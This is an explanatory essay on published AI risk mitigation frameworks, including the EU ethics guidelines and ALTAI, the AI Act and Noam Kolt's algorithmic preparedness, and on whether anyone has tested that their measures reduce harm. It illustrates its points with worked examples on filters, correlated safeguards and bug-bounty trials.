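# Frameworks for reducing AI risk, and whether anyone has tested that they work

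## What a mitigation framework is, and the claim that none tests its measures

An AI risk mitigation framework is a published, structured set of measures or principles for reducing harm from artificial intelligence (AI), intended for companies, regulators or other organisations to follow. Frameworks range from a few broad aims to more than a hundred specific actions, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or protecting employees who report safety problems. Governments, standards bodies, researchers and industry groups have written many of them since 2019. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) names six and says that such proposals come without a systematic assessment of whether the measures work. If this is right, a company could follow every measure in a framework without knowing whether doing so made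 anyone safer.

### Risk, mitigation and the models in question

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, defines risk as the probability that a harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm (European Commission, *Article 3*). *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, gives almost the same definition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A measure can therefore reduce risk by lowering either the probability or the severity. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison makes a poisoning less likely, while a hospital's stock of antidote only makes it less severe.

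Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, call both kinds of action mitigations. Following the Society for Risk Analysis, they define a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". In ordinary use, a mitigation (or measure) is an action that somebody expects to reduce a risk. Read strictly, the definition is narrower, because it excludes actions that fail, such as a filter that everybody gets round. Hardly anyone uses the word so strictly, and Saeri and colleagues do not either. They collected 831 mitigations from 13 documents dated 2023 to 2025 and sorted nearly all of them into 23 groups, and they note that their classification does not cover each one's effectiveness, cost or interactions with the others.

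Their collection also shows how varied frameworks are. It includes government guidance, academic reports, material for standards writers and a bill from the California legislature. They drew 10 mitigations from the bill and 203 from a single document by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found no explicit or implicit link between the measures and particular risks in four of the 13 documents. This makes the measures harder to test, because it is hard to look for a reduction in a harm that nobody has named. Inconsistent vocabulary also makes testing harder. "Red teaming" (roughly, attacking a system to find its weaknesses) refers to different actions by different people from one document to the next, so we may learn little about one company's red teaming from a good result for another's.

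Most recent frameworks deal with general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The AI Act defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. Older documents often use "foundation model" for much the same thing. Frontier AI means the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time, so a model stops being frontier AI once enough others overtake it.

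The Act's definition of "systemic risk" also shifts as the most advanced models improve. It covers risks that are specific to capabilities at or above the level of those models and that have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through their effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission describes these more plainly as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Bengio and colleagues instead use the term for what happens to society when AI comes into wide use, such as the loss of jobs. The EU's definition is the relevant one here because EU law prompted the paper by Uuk and colleagues.

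### Principles, processes, standards and laws

Frameworks differ in how precise they are and in who, if anyone, can enforce them. A principle states an aim, such as that AI systems should be safe, and two companies can both accept it and do entirely different things. A process is a series of steps. If the worry is that a model might help a novice make a biological weapon, the company might test the model for this ability before release, have a named manager review the result, and add safeguards if the score passes a level fixed beforehand. A standard is a specification agreed on by a recognised body, ideally with enough detail for an outsider to check a company's work against it. A law makes some part of this compulsory, usually with penalties.

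The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary but tied to a law, the AI Act. According to the European Commission's press release *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (July 2025), 13 independent experts developed the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. It is meant to help companies comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025 and became enforceable against new models a year later. Companies don't have to sign, but according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, those that do can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act once the EU authorities have judged the code adequate. A company that opts out of a chapter can't do this for the matters that chapter covers.

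Precise standards make it easier to check whether a company does what it promised, and legal force gives the company a stronger reason to do it. Neither is evidence that the promised measures reduce risk, since a law can require measures that have no effect.

### The claim and its occasion

Uuk and colleagues, who worked at the Future of Life Institute, KU Leuven, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Stanford University, dated their paper 14 November 2024. Existing proposals, they wrote, "lack systematic assessment of intervention effectiveness". They named six:

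- the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019;
- "algorithmic preparedness", a set of principles by the legal scholar Noam Kolt;
- the UK government's list of safety processes for frontier AI developers;
- the guidance on deploying models from the Partnership on AI, a body that brings together companies and civil society groups;
- a risk management profile for general-purpose AI by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley;
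- the interim International Scientific Report of May 2024, the forerunner of the International AI Safety Report.

The list includes both a statement of ethical aims and a review of the scientific literature. These serve different purposes, so it would be odd to expect the same kind of testing from both.

The sentence could also mean either that these six documents do not assess how well their own measures work, or that nobody has assessed this anywhere. The second claim is much stronger, and six documents could not establish it, because a careful experiment on one of the measures might have appeared in a computer science journal that none of them cites. Uuk and colleagues lean towards the second claim in their abstract, where they call the effectiveness of mitigations "underexplored", though that is weaker than "unexplored".

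They had a practical reason to raise the matter when they did. The AI Act places duties on the companies behind the most capable models, and a code of practice was to supply the detail. The Act's *Article 56 codes of practice* set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, less than six months after the date on the paper. Drafting was already under way. *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Lacourt, 2024) described a public consultation and four working groups, whose subjects included assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The drafters therefore had to decide within months which of the hundreds of measures on offer to favour. Without evidence of the measures' effects, they would have to rely on familiarity, existing company practice or expert opinion.

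Policymakers who wait for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm, but acting early may entrench measures that do not work. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". As a stopgap, Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts to judge a range of measures. They also called for data on incident rates and safety outcomes, which a survey of opinion cannot supply.

### What a test of effectiveness needs

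The effectiveness of a measure is how much it reduces harm or risk compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so an evaluator needs a comparison to stand in for it, as well as an outcome to count and some way to rule out other causes.

The outcome measured should be a harm, or something with a known connection to a harm. The number of dangerous requests a model refuses is easy to count, but it is only a proxy for the number of people harmed. Direct counts of harm are scarce. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of risk management practices "remains limited". They said the lack of incident reporting and monitoring was one reason the practices are hard to assess.

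Even perfect reporting would provide little evidence of whether a measure prevents the worst harms, because they are so rare. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any year and a measure halves this to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then about 90% without the measure (0.99 to the tenth power) and about 95% with it, so a decade without a disaster would be almost no evidence either way.

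A simple way to test a measure is to compare results before and after it is introduced. For example, reports of misuse might fall in April after a developer installs a filter in March. But the attackers may have moved to another product for unrelated reasons, or the developer may have changed how it counts reports. The usual remedy is to randomly assign people to a version with the measure or one without it, so that the two groups differ, apart from chance, only in the measure. AI researchers already use similar comparisons to study danger. An uplift study measures how much an AI model improves people's performance on a task compared with a baseline, such as an internet search. Researchers could run the same experiment with a safeguard switched on for one group and off for the other, which would show how much of that ability the safeguard removes.

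The choice of outcome can change the answer a great deal, as some invented numbers for a filter show. Suppose that 1,000 people each try once to get a model's help with a crime, and that every success does the same amount of harm. Without a filter, 20 of them succeed. With the filter, 5 do. The filter has blocked 15 of 20 successes, a reduction of 75%. If the developer assigned the attempts to the two conditions at random, this is a respectable result. (Few developers would leave real criminals unfiltered for the sake of a control group, so hired testers would probably have to play the part.)

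Now suppose that 10 of the 15 blocked users go to another company's model and succeed there. Total successes are 5 plus 10, which makes 15, against 20 without the filter. Harm has fallen by 25%. In general, if the filter blocks a share *b* of the successes and a share *s* of the blocked users succeed elsewhere, then

net reduction = *b* × (1 − *s*),

which here is 0.75 × (1 − 10/15) = 0.25. If all 15 found help elsewhere, the net reduction would be zero, and the developer's own records would still show 75%. Both figures are correct. The 75% is the fall in misuse of one product, and the 25% is the fall in harm to the public.

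How many blocked users succeed elsewhere depends on what other models can do. According to the second update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A determined user can therefore probably find another model to help with a crime that last year's best model could already assist. Fewer alternatives exist for help that only the newest models can give, so the true figure is closer to 75%, at least for some months. A developer who counts only the 1,000 attempts could also underestimate the filter's effect, because the count leaves out anyone who heard about the filter and was deterred from trying.

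### Whether companies comply, what experts think and what happens

Adherence means that an organisation does what a framework requires. If the company in the example had only promised a filter, someone would first need to check that it had installed one. Much of the checking in this field is of this kind. Bengio and colleagues define an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system conforms to standards, policies or procedures, so an audit is primarily a test of adherence. They also report a study which found that AI companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. This finding is a reason to doubt promises, but it doesn't show whether the companies that kept theirs reduced any harm, since a company could keep every promise and still run a filter that makes no difference to the public.

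An evaluator could instead ask specialists how well they expect the filter to work. Their answers measure perceived effectiveness, which is an opinion. That opinion may be sound, and it may be the best guide available where nobody has run a test. Specialists might well consider users who switch to another model, whom the developer's own figures leave out. But the respondents in Uuk and colleagues' survey rated measures on the assumption that companies would carry them out well. Even accurate ratings made on that assumption would overstate the effectiveness of a measure that companies tend to carry out badly.

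Adherence and effectiveness are separate questions, but adherence can affect effectiveness. If every developer of a comparable model installed a similar filter, fewer of the 15 blocked users would find help elsewhere, and each company's filter would be more effective. The 25% in the example therefore depends on both the filter and what other companies do, and a test at a single company could not separate their effects.

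Three questions apply to each of these frameworks. Does it grade its measures by the strength of the evidence for them? Does it tell users to check that the measures work? Has anyone measured outcomes with and without it? The document alone is enough to answer the first two, which concern the narrow reading of the claim. The third concerns the broad reading, and the answer may be in work by people who didn't write the framework.

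## The EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI

*Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 8 April 2019, is the oldest of the six frameworks. The High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote it. The European Commission had brought this group of 52 people from universities, companies and civil society together in June 2018. The group published a draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines are voluntary. They predate the general-purpose models that most later frameworks deal with and suit systems built for one job, such as predicting crime, assessing financial risk or ranking job applicants.

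### From principle to checklist

According to the guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, where "robust" means that a system works reliably both technically and in its social setting. The experts gave no guidance on lawfulness, as the Commission notes in *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and simply assumed that companies would obey the law. They based the rest on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system reached its decision). From these they derived seven requirements:

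- human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and keep control of the system;
- technical robustness and safety: the system resists attack, gives accurate and reproducible results, and has a fallback plan;
- privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and looks after the quality of all its data;
- transparency: the organisation can trace and explain the system's decisions, and people know when they are dealing with an AI;
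- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias, and people with disabilities can use it;
- societal and environmental well-being: the organisation considers the effects on society, other living beings and future generations;
- accountability: somebody answers for the results, auditors can examine the system, and people it has harmed can get redress.

Few companies would object to anything on this list, but it is too general for most of them to act on, so the experts added a set of questions for companies to ask themselves. The High-Level Expert Group on AI published the final version in July 2020 as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self assessment*.

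Suppose a recruiter uses software to rank 300 job applicants and interviews the top ten. The principle of respect for human autonomy suggests that people, not software, should decide whom to hire. The requirement of human oversight makes this more specific, and ALTAI offers three ways to arrange that oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision, so the recruiter might have to approve each rejection. With a human on the loop, people can intervene during the design and then monitor the system in operation, perhaps by reviewing a sample of rejections each month. With a human in command, someone oversees the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and can decide not to use it, for instance for senior posts.

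The firm has to state which of these arrangements it uses. It then answers questions such as whether its overseers have had specific training, whether it has procedures to stop users from relying too much on the system, and whether a "stop button" or similar procedure can safely abort an operation.

A firm could truthfully answer yes to all of this even if the recruiter never looks past the tenth name, because the oversight questions are about whether a procedure exists. To find out whether the procedure has any effect, the firm could hide 20 strong applications in the bottom half of the ranking and count how many the recruiter picks out. If she picks out none, her oversight is a formality. None of the oversight questions calls for such a test.

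Other parts of ALTAI do cover monitoring. One question is whether the firm has defined risk metrics and a process to measure risks continuously. The experts also recommend a fundamental rights assessment before the firm starts the checklist, including testing and monitoring for discrimination by sex, ethnic origin, age and other characteristics. But they don't say what level of discrimination would be unacceptable, ask for a comparison with hiring without the software, or rank their suggestions by the strength of the evidence for them.

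Organisations that assess themselves with ALTAI may pick the questions that seem relevant and add their own. The experts state in a disclaimer that they do not guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the seven requirements.

### What the pilot collected

Before finalising the checklist, the experts piloted its first version with more than 350 stakeholders from 26 June to 1 December 2019. When the pilot began, the Commission invited organisations to test the list and "see how robust it is in practice" (*EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing*, 2019, republished by AIhub). The feedback came from two public questionnaires (one for technical and one for non-technical respondents), fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies, and an online forum where participants could share good practice.

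According to the notes on ALTAI's web version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, the feedback pointed to four areas for improvement: feasibility, content, structure, and the relation to existing rules and practices. The experts shortened the list, removed duplicate questions and made the wording consistent. They also used fewer adjectives that readers could interpret differently, separated legal obligations from recommendations, and let users of the web version skip questions that an earlier answer had made irrelevant.

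These changes are sensible, but they all concern the questionnaire's usability. The pilot did not measure whether firms that used the list later discriminated less, made fewer errors or received fewer complaints than other firms. It also had no comparison group, and its participants had volunteered, so they were probably more interested in AI ethics than the average firm. The European Commission nevertheless describes the list as a tool for protecting users from unnecessary risks.

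A pilot of this size could have included a small experiment. The Commission might have given the list to half of the participating makers of hiring software in June and to the other half in December, then run the same fictitious applications through every product just before the second group received it. If the first group's products treated equally qualified applicants more equally than the second group's did, that would have been evidence that the list worked. However, the 350 stakeholders were of many kinds and may have included too few firms with comparable products.

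### An experiment with a code of ethics

The closest thing to a direct test of such a document predates the guidelines and concerns a different text, the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for people who work in computing. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States. They had asked for developers with at least five years' experience.

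The researchers asked participants to imagine starting work as lead developer at a fictional company, and randomly assigned them to two groups. They told 34 students and 56 professionals only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other 29 students and 49 professionals that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a brief version and linked to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, most of them based on questions that programmers had posted online, and chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

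The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals. The researchers tracked whether the students opened the page with the code or stayed on the company description for at least 30 seconds. The result was the same without the two students who did neither.

This is a careful study, but it can only rule out large effects. With groups of about 50, the shares choosing an answer have to differ by roughly 20 percentage points to be statistically significant, and by more after correcting for testing 11 dilemmas at once. On the dilemma about collecting user data, 59% of the professionals who saw the code chose the second of the two answers, against 46% of those who did not. Among students, the figures were 52% and 35%. Both gaps go in the same direction but could easily be chance. On some dilemmas, there was also little room for the code to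 improve people's answers. For example, 32 of the 34 students who did not see the code already chose to stay late at the office rather than download company data to a personal drive.

Members of the comparison group had just read that their employer cared strongly about ethics, so the experiment compared the text of a code with a general appeal to ethics. A company that had never mentioned ethics before adopting a code might see a larger change. But participants only said what they intended to do, and a developer with a deadline and an impatient manager may be harder to influence than someone filling in a questionnaire.

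Earlier results are mixed. McNamara and colleagues modelled their experiment on a 1998 study by Margaret Anne Cleek and Sherry Lynn Leonard, which found that corporate codes had no significant effect on business students. But they cite six studies from 1979 to 2003 in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code. Those studies also used simulated decisions, so the difference between the laboratory and real life can't alone explain the disagreement.

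One result in the 2018 experiment does suggest that what people read can affect their choices. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected emissions tests and lowered the car's pollution while they ran. None of the 19 students who recognised the story would write such software, while 12 of the other 44 would. The researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that reviews software engineering research, also cautions that the sample was very small. Still, it would take little effort to test whether a page about a real scandal does more than a page of principles.

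The experiment is most relevant to the EU guidelines' four principles, which a developer might read once and forget. It is weaker evidence about ALTAI, because the experts recommend that a team of designers, data scientists, lawyers, managers and front-line staff complete the checklist together. A team that has to discuss how its software could fail might notice something that a person reading a code of ethics alone would miss, though it is unknown whether teams do notice more.

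### Ethics washing, or groundwork for a law

Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group and a professor of philosophy at the University of Mainz, thought the guidelines would mainly serve industry. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an op-ed for the German newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, he called them a case of ethical whitewashing. "Ethics washing" is talk about ethics that makes companies look responsible and helps them put off binding rules.

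Metzinger's main evidence was the loss of the "red lines", uses of AI that Europe would rule out whatever the benefits. The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch reports in *No red lines* that Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were first assigned to define them. The two held several workshops and drew up a number of red lines. Three weeks before the guidelines were launched, in slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) wrote that no non-negotiable red lines remained. He also called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" and said their concrete recommendations had no real normative substance. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, agreed with him about the whitewashing, but Häggström was not neutral, because he had worked with Metzinger on text that the group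 did not adopt.

Metzinger was less hostile to the guidelines than his headline suggested. In an excerpt that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reprinted as *Expert commentary*, he described them as a compromise he was not proud of, but also as the best in the world on the subject. He called the phrase "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. The distinction matters because promises about a ranking program are kept or broken by the firm that sells it, and calling the program trustworthy may distract buyers from asking about the firm.

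Defenders of the guidelines usually argue, with some justification, that they prepared the way for binding law. In June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines, the same experts gave the Commission 33 recommendations. They urged policymakers to check whether existing laws were still adequate, to regulate according to risk, and to adopt new measures where people needed protection. The Commission proposed a law along these lines in 2021, and it became the AI Act. But in 2020, two ethicists from the group had complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission's White Paper on AI had ignored its own experts.

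The Act disproves the strongest version of the charge, that ethical guidelines would replace regulation. The guidelines may still have delayed regulation, but nobody knows when the EU would have legislated without them. The fact that the Act came after the guidelines also does not show that they led to it. The text of the Act is better evidence of their influence.

### What the AI Act took over

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, puts detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, requires openness about certain others (such as chatbots), and sets no rules for the rest. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. The bans are red lines of the kind Metzinger wanted. The European Commission's *AI Act* now lists nine, including bans on social scoring and on untargeted scraping of the internet or security camera footage to build facial recognition databases.

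The ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. A provider can break it unintentionally if such images are a foreseeable result and its safeguards are inadequate. Under the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, adequate safeguards match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. This is much closer to a demand for evidence than anything in ALTAI, although the provider has to show a reduction in its own product's output of such material, not in abuse overall.

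The Act classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. Recital 27 restates the guidelines' seven requirements as non-binding principles, but the articles on high-risk systems make much of their content compulsory, including data governance, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, override its output and halt it, with a stop button if necessary. Almost every one of these duties corresponds to a question in ALTAI. The employer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act leaves environmental well-being mostly to voluntary codes of conduct, even for high-risk systems.

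The Act also goes beyond the guidelines on testing. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and to judge whether the risk that remains after its risk-reduction measures is acceptable. The provider therefore has to check the results of those measures in some way, but the article does not require a comparison group.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, they were to take effect a year later. The 2026 regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also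 gives the new dates.

The lawmakers said they postponed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service has since updated. The postponement has not satisfied critics who consider the duties excessive. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

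The new dates still leave a gap, because the duties will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. If our firm starts selling its ranking software in November 2027 and then doesn't significantly change its design, private employers can keep using it outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply.

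The delay means there can be no results before 2028 on whether human oversight and the other duties reduce harm. It also leaves a year to measure how hiring software treats applicants before the rules apply. Without that baseline, a later improvement would be hard to detect. Older systems that the duties don't cover could serve as a comparison group, but a poor one, since firms that redesign their products probably differ from firms that don't.

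The Omnibus does make bias easier to measure. Checking whether a ranking disadvantages an ethnic minority requires knowing which applicants belong to it, and EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of such information. The original Act let the makers of high-risk systems use it to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The 2026 Omnibus extends this permission to organisations that use the systems, so an employer can check how the software treats its own applicants instead of relying on the seller's claims.

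## Algorithmic preparedness: Noam Kolt's five principles

Noam Kolt wrote *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) for lawmakers and regulators, whereas the EU's expert group wrote mainly for organisations that build or use a particular AI system. The article is about disasters on the scale of a pandemic or a financial crash. Kolt, then a doctoral candidate in law at the University of Toronto, posted a draft in March 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, and the Washington University Law Review published the article the following year. His "algorithmic preparedness" consists of five principles for designing regulation. For one of them, he sketches an experiment to test whether a measure works.

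### Black swans and who pays for them

The writer Nassim Taleb popularised the term "black swan" for an event that is unexpected, has an extreme impact and seems predictable only in hindsight. Kolt gives the 2008 recession, COVID-19 and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as examples, though he acknowledges in a footnote that Taleb objects to calling COVID-19 a black swan. Kolt uses the term loosely. Somebody has already imagined most of the AI disasters he discusses, such as an attack on air traffic through a flaw in the AI that controls it, but nobody knows when they might happen or how likely they are. The looser meaning suits his purpose, since it would be hard to prepare for something that nobody could imagine.

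Kolt argues that companies will not deal with these risks unless governments make them, because a company that holds back a model to make it safer may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and because most of the damage falls on other people. In his example, an AI coding tool produces code with a security hole. The main victims are the users of the finished software, who have never dealt with the toolmaker. They may be unable to prove whose fault the hole was, each may lose too little to sue, and their total losses may be more than the company or its insurer could pay. Programmers often can't judge how secure the code is, so they have little reason to pay extra for a safer tool.

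Suppose, for example, that a flaw has a 1% chance each year of causing €1 billion of damage, and that a safeguard costing €2 million a year would remove it. The safeguard would save society an expected €10 million a year. But if the company would have to pay for only €50 million of the damage, the safeguard would save the company an expected €0.5 million a year. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the company won't buy it.

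Kolt doubts that professional norms can make up for this. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring authors to discuss the wider effects of their research. Kolt cites an interview study of AI researchers, which concluded that ethical review did not filter out harmful papers and only encouraged people to change what they wrote. This is one of the few places where he reports evidence on whether a measure works, but the evidence is weak because interviews can't show what researchers would have published without the requirement.

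### Three gaps and what the law has done since

Kolt looked for protection against such disasters in the American and European proposals of the time, including a voluntary risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and a November 2022 draft of the EU's AI Act. He found gaps in their coverage of general-purpose systems, misuse, and what he calls systemic risk, meaning the erosion of social and political institutions.

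The first draft of the Act, from 2021, did not mention general-purpose systems. The 2022 draft covered them only if they might serve a high-risk purpose, and even then exempted them from some duties, including reporting serious incidents. A company could avoid the remaining duties by telling users in the manual not to use the system for anything high-risk.

Under Article 55 of the final Act, makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after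 gaining its powers. By late November, the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Of Kolt's three gaps, this one has narrowed the most.

Kolt's most alarming example of misuse is a drug-discovery system that researchers adapted to design chemical weapons, which produced 40,000 designs in less than six hours. The 2022 draft of the Act mentioned misuse in only two of its operative provisions, and it exempted systems built solely for scientific research, although a criminal could use such a system as easily as a commercial one. The final Act does more to address misuse. Its recitals list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the systemic risks of general-purpose models, as Uuk and colleagues note, and a new ban covers systems that generate intimate images without consent. However,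 the Act keeps the research exemption and does not forbid developers from publishing powerful models for anyone to download, a practice that particularly worried Kolt.

His main example of systemic risk is the software that chooses what people see on sites such as YouTube. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that software designed to maximise clicks can do so by making its users more predictable, and that people with extreme political views are more predictable than others. A slight shift in many people's opinions could change an election result without any voter suffering harm that a court would recognise. Kolt thought the draft Act was poorly suited to this kind of risk because it grew out of product safety law, which protects individual consumers.

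The final Act's recitals list negative effects on democratic processes among the systemic risks. But the Act's rules on such risks apply only to the most capable general-purpose models, which do not include a video site's recommendation software. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, is more relevant because, as Kolt notes, it requires very large online platforms to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of their algorithms.

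### Anticipation, diversification and scalability

Kolt's first principle, anticipation, is that regulators should try to foresee large-scale harm instead of waiting for it. Acting early is often cheaper than repairing the damage, and it leaves governments free to choose another policy later. It also matters because compensation cannot make up for some losses.

The difficulty is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, nobody can predict its social consequences. By the time the consequences are obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For instance, a government could easily have changed the design of social networks in 2005, but had little reason to try.

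Kolt's answer is to learn about problems sooner. Governments could test the newest models themselves or hire others to do it. They could also require developers to audit their own systems and report what they find, and protect or even pay employees who reveal dangers. These measures would help with the first half of the dilemma but less with the second, since a regulator who knows about a danger must still be able to change the rules in time. Kolt complains that the draft Act had a cumbersome procedure for adding new uses to its high-risk list. Collingridge recommended decisions that governments can later reverse.

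Kolt cites the legal scholar Bryan Choi, who argues that software errors are inevitable and that the law should therefore concentrate on limiting the damage they cause rather than on anticipating them. This is a good reason not to rely on foresight alone, but not a reason to abandon it, because the law can try to prevent harm and also limit the damage when prevention fails.

Diversification, the second principle, means using several different measures whose failures are not correlated. The idea comes from finance, where investors spread their money so that one bankruptcy won't ruin them. Suppose that two safeguards each fail with probability *p*, and that the correlation between their failures is *ρ* (0 if they fail independently, 1 if they always fail together). The probability that both fail is

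*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If each of two safeguards fails 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time when their failures are independent and 5.5% of the time when the correlation is 0.5. When the correlation is 1, both fail 10% of the time, so the second safeguard adds nothing. Two filters built on the same language model might be close to this, because a disguised request that gets past one would probably get past the other. A filter and an identity check on customers are less likely to fail together. Testing safeguards one at a time measures their failure rates, *p*, but not the correlation, *ρ*, so good separate results aren't enough to work out how safe the combination is.

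Kolt wants variety in three respects. Regulators should deal with every stage of an AI system's life, including research and development. When he wrote, a public database covered incidents involving AI systems already in use, but there was no equivalent for incidents in the laboratory. Regulators should also spread duties among different companies, for example by making chip manufacturers and cloud providers vet their customers. Finally, there should be more than one regulator. He is attracted to "regulatory markets", in which private auditing firms compete for AI companies' business while the government sets the goals.

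This last idea is in tension with his own account of competition. If AI companies cut corners to win customers, auditors who depend on those companies for income might do the same, and the most lenient auditor might get the most work. The government could prevent this by checking whether the companies that each auditor approves cause less harm. But that would require the measurements of effectiveness that are missing.

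The third principle, scalability, is that regulation should keep working as AI systems grow in number and complexity. Kolt mainly criticizes human oversight, which the EU's ethics guidelines recommend and the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. If one person can properly review 200 decisions a day, a system that makes a million decisions a day would need 5,000 reviewers. Kolt adds that the cost would fall hardest on people who can't afford a human lawyer or doctor and might benefit most from a cheap automated service.

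He also questioned whether the EU had the staff to carry out its plans. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the Commission's new powers took effect. Kolt would rather have regulators invest in automated auditing than hire many officials. Automated auditing may be unavoidable, but it can conflict with diversification, because an AI auditor may share the blind spots of the AI it audits. Kolt concedes that some automated methods will fail or even backfire, and concludes that regulators have to experiment.

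### A trial of a bounty scheme

The fourth principle is that regulators should continually explore new strategies and evaluate both new and old ones. Kolt complains that the proposals he studied "entrench many untested strategies for governing AI". For example, they all prioritized transparency, although explanations of how a system works might prove impossible to provide or useless in practice. Uuk and colleagues later made a similar complaint about frameworks, including Kolt's.

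To show what he means by evaluation, Kolt describes an imaginary trial. Policymakers are disappointed with the existing arrangements for reporting AI safety incidents, so they set up a bounty scheme. Technologists and members of the public receive money for finding vulnerabilities in high-risk AI systems. The evaluation has three steps:

1. The policymakers compare the quantity and quality of the safety information from the scheme with what the existing arrangements produce.
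2. They randomly assign the bounty hunters to groups that receive different rewards, to discover which rewards bring in the most important information.
3. If the scheme seems to be an improvement, they deliberately plant vulnerabilities in several high-risk systems and see whether anyone finds them.

The first comparison is the least reliable. Paid hunters differ in skill and motivation from the people who already file incident reports, and some of the flaws the hunters find might have been discovered anyway.

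Random assignment makes the second step much stronger. Suppose the policymakers randomly divide 300 hunters into three groups of 100 and offer them €1,000, €5,000 or €20,000 for each serious flaw. If the best-paid group finds twice as many flaws as the worst-paid group, and the difference is too large to be chance, the reward is the likely cause. The policymakers would have to stop the groups from trading flaws, since a hunter in the €1,000 group could get a larger reward by having someone in the €20,000 group report the flaw.

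The planted flaws help policymakers estimate how many real flaws the hunters have missed. Without them, a report of 60 flaws could mean that the hunters have found nearly all of the real flaws or hardly any. Suppose the policymakers plant 40 flaws and the hunters find 30 of them, or 75%, along with 60 real ones. If real flaws are equally easy to find, those 60 are also about 75% of the total, so the system had about 80 real flaws (60 ÷ 0.75) and about 20 remain. Software engineers call this technique error seeding. It underestimates the number of remaining flaws if the planted flaws are easier to find than the real ones, which is likely when the person planting them has little imagination. Criminals could find the planted flaws too, so it would be wiser to put them in copies of the systems that nobody is using.

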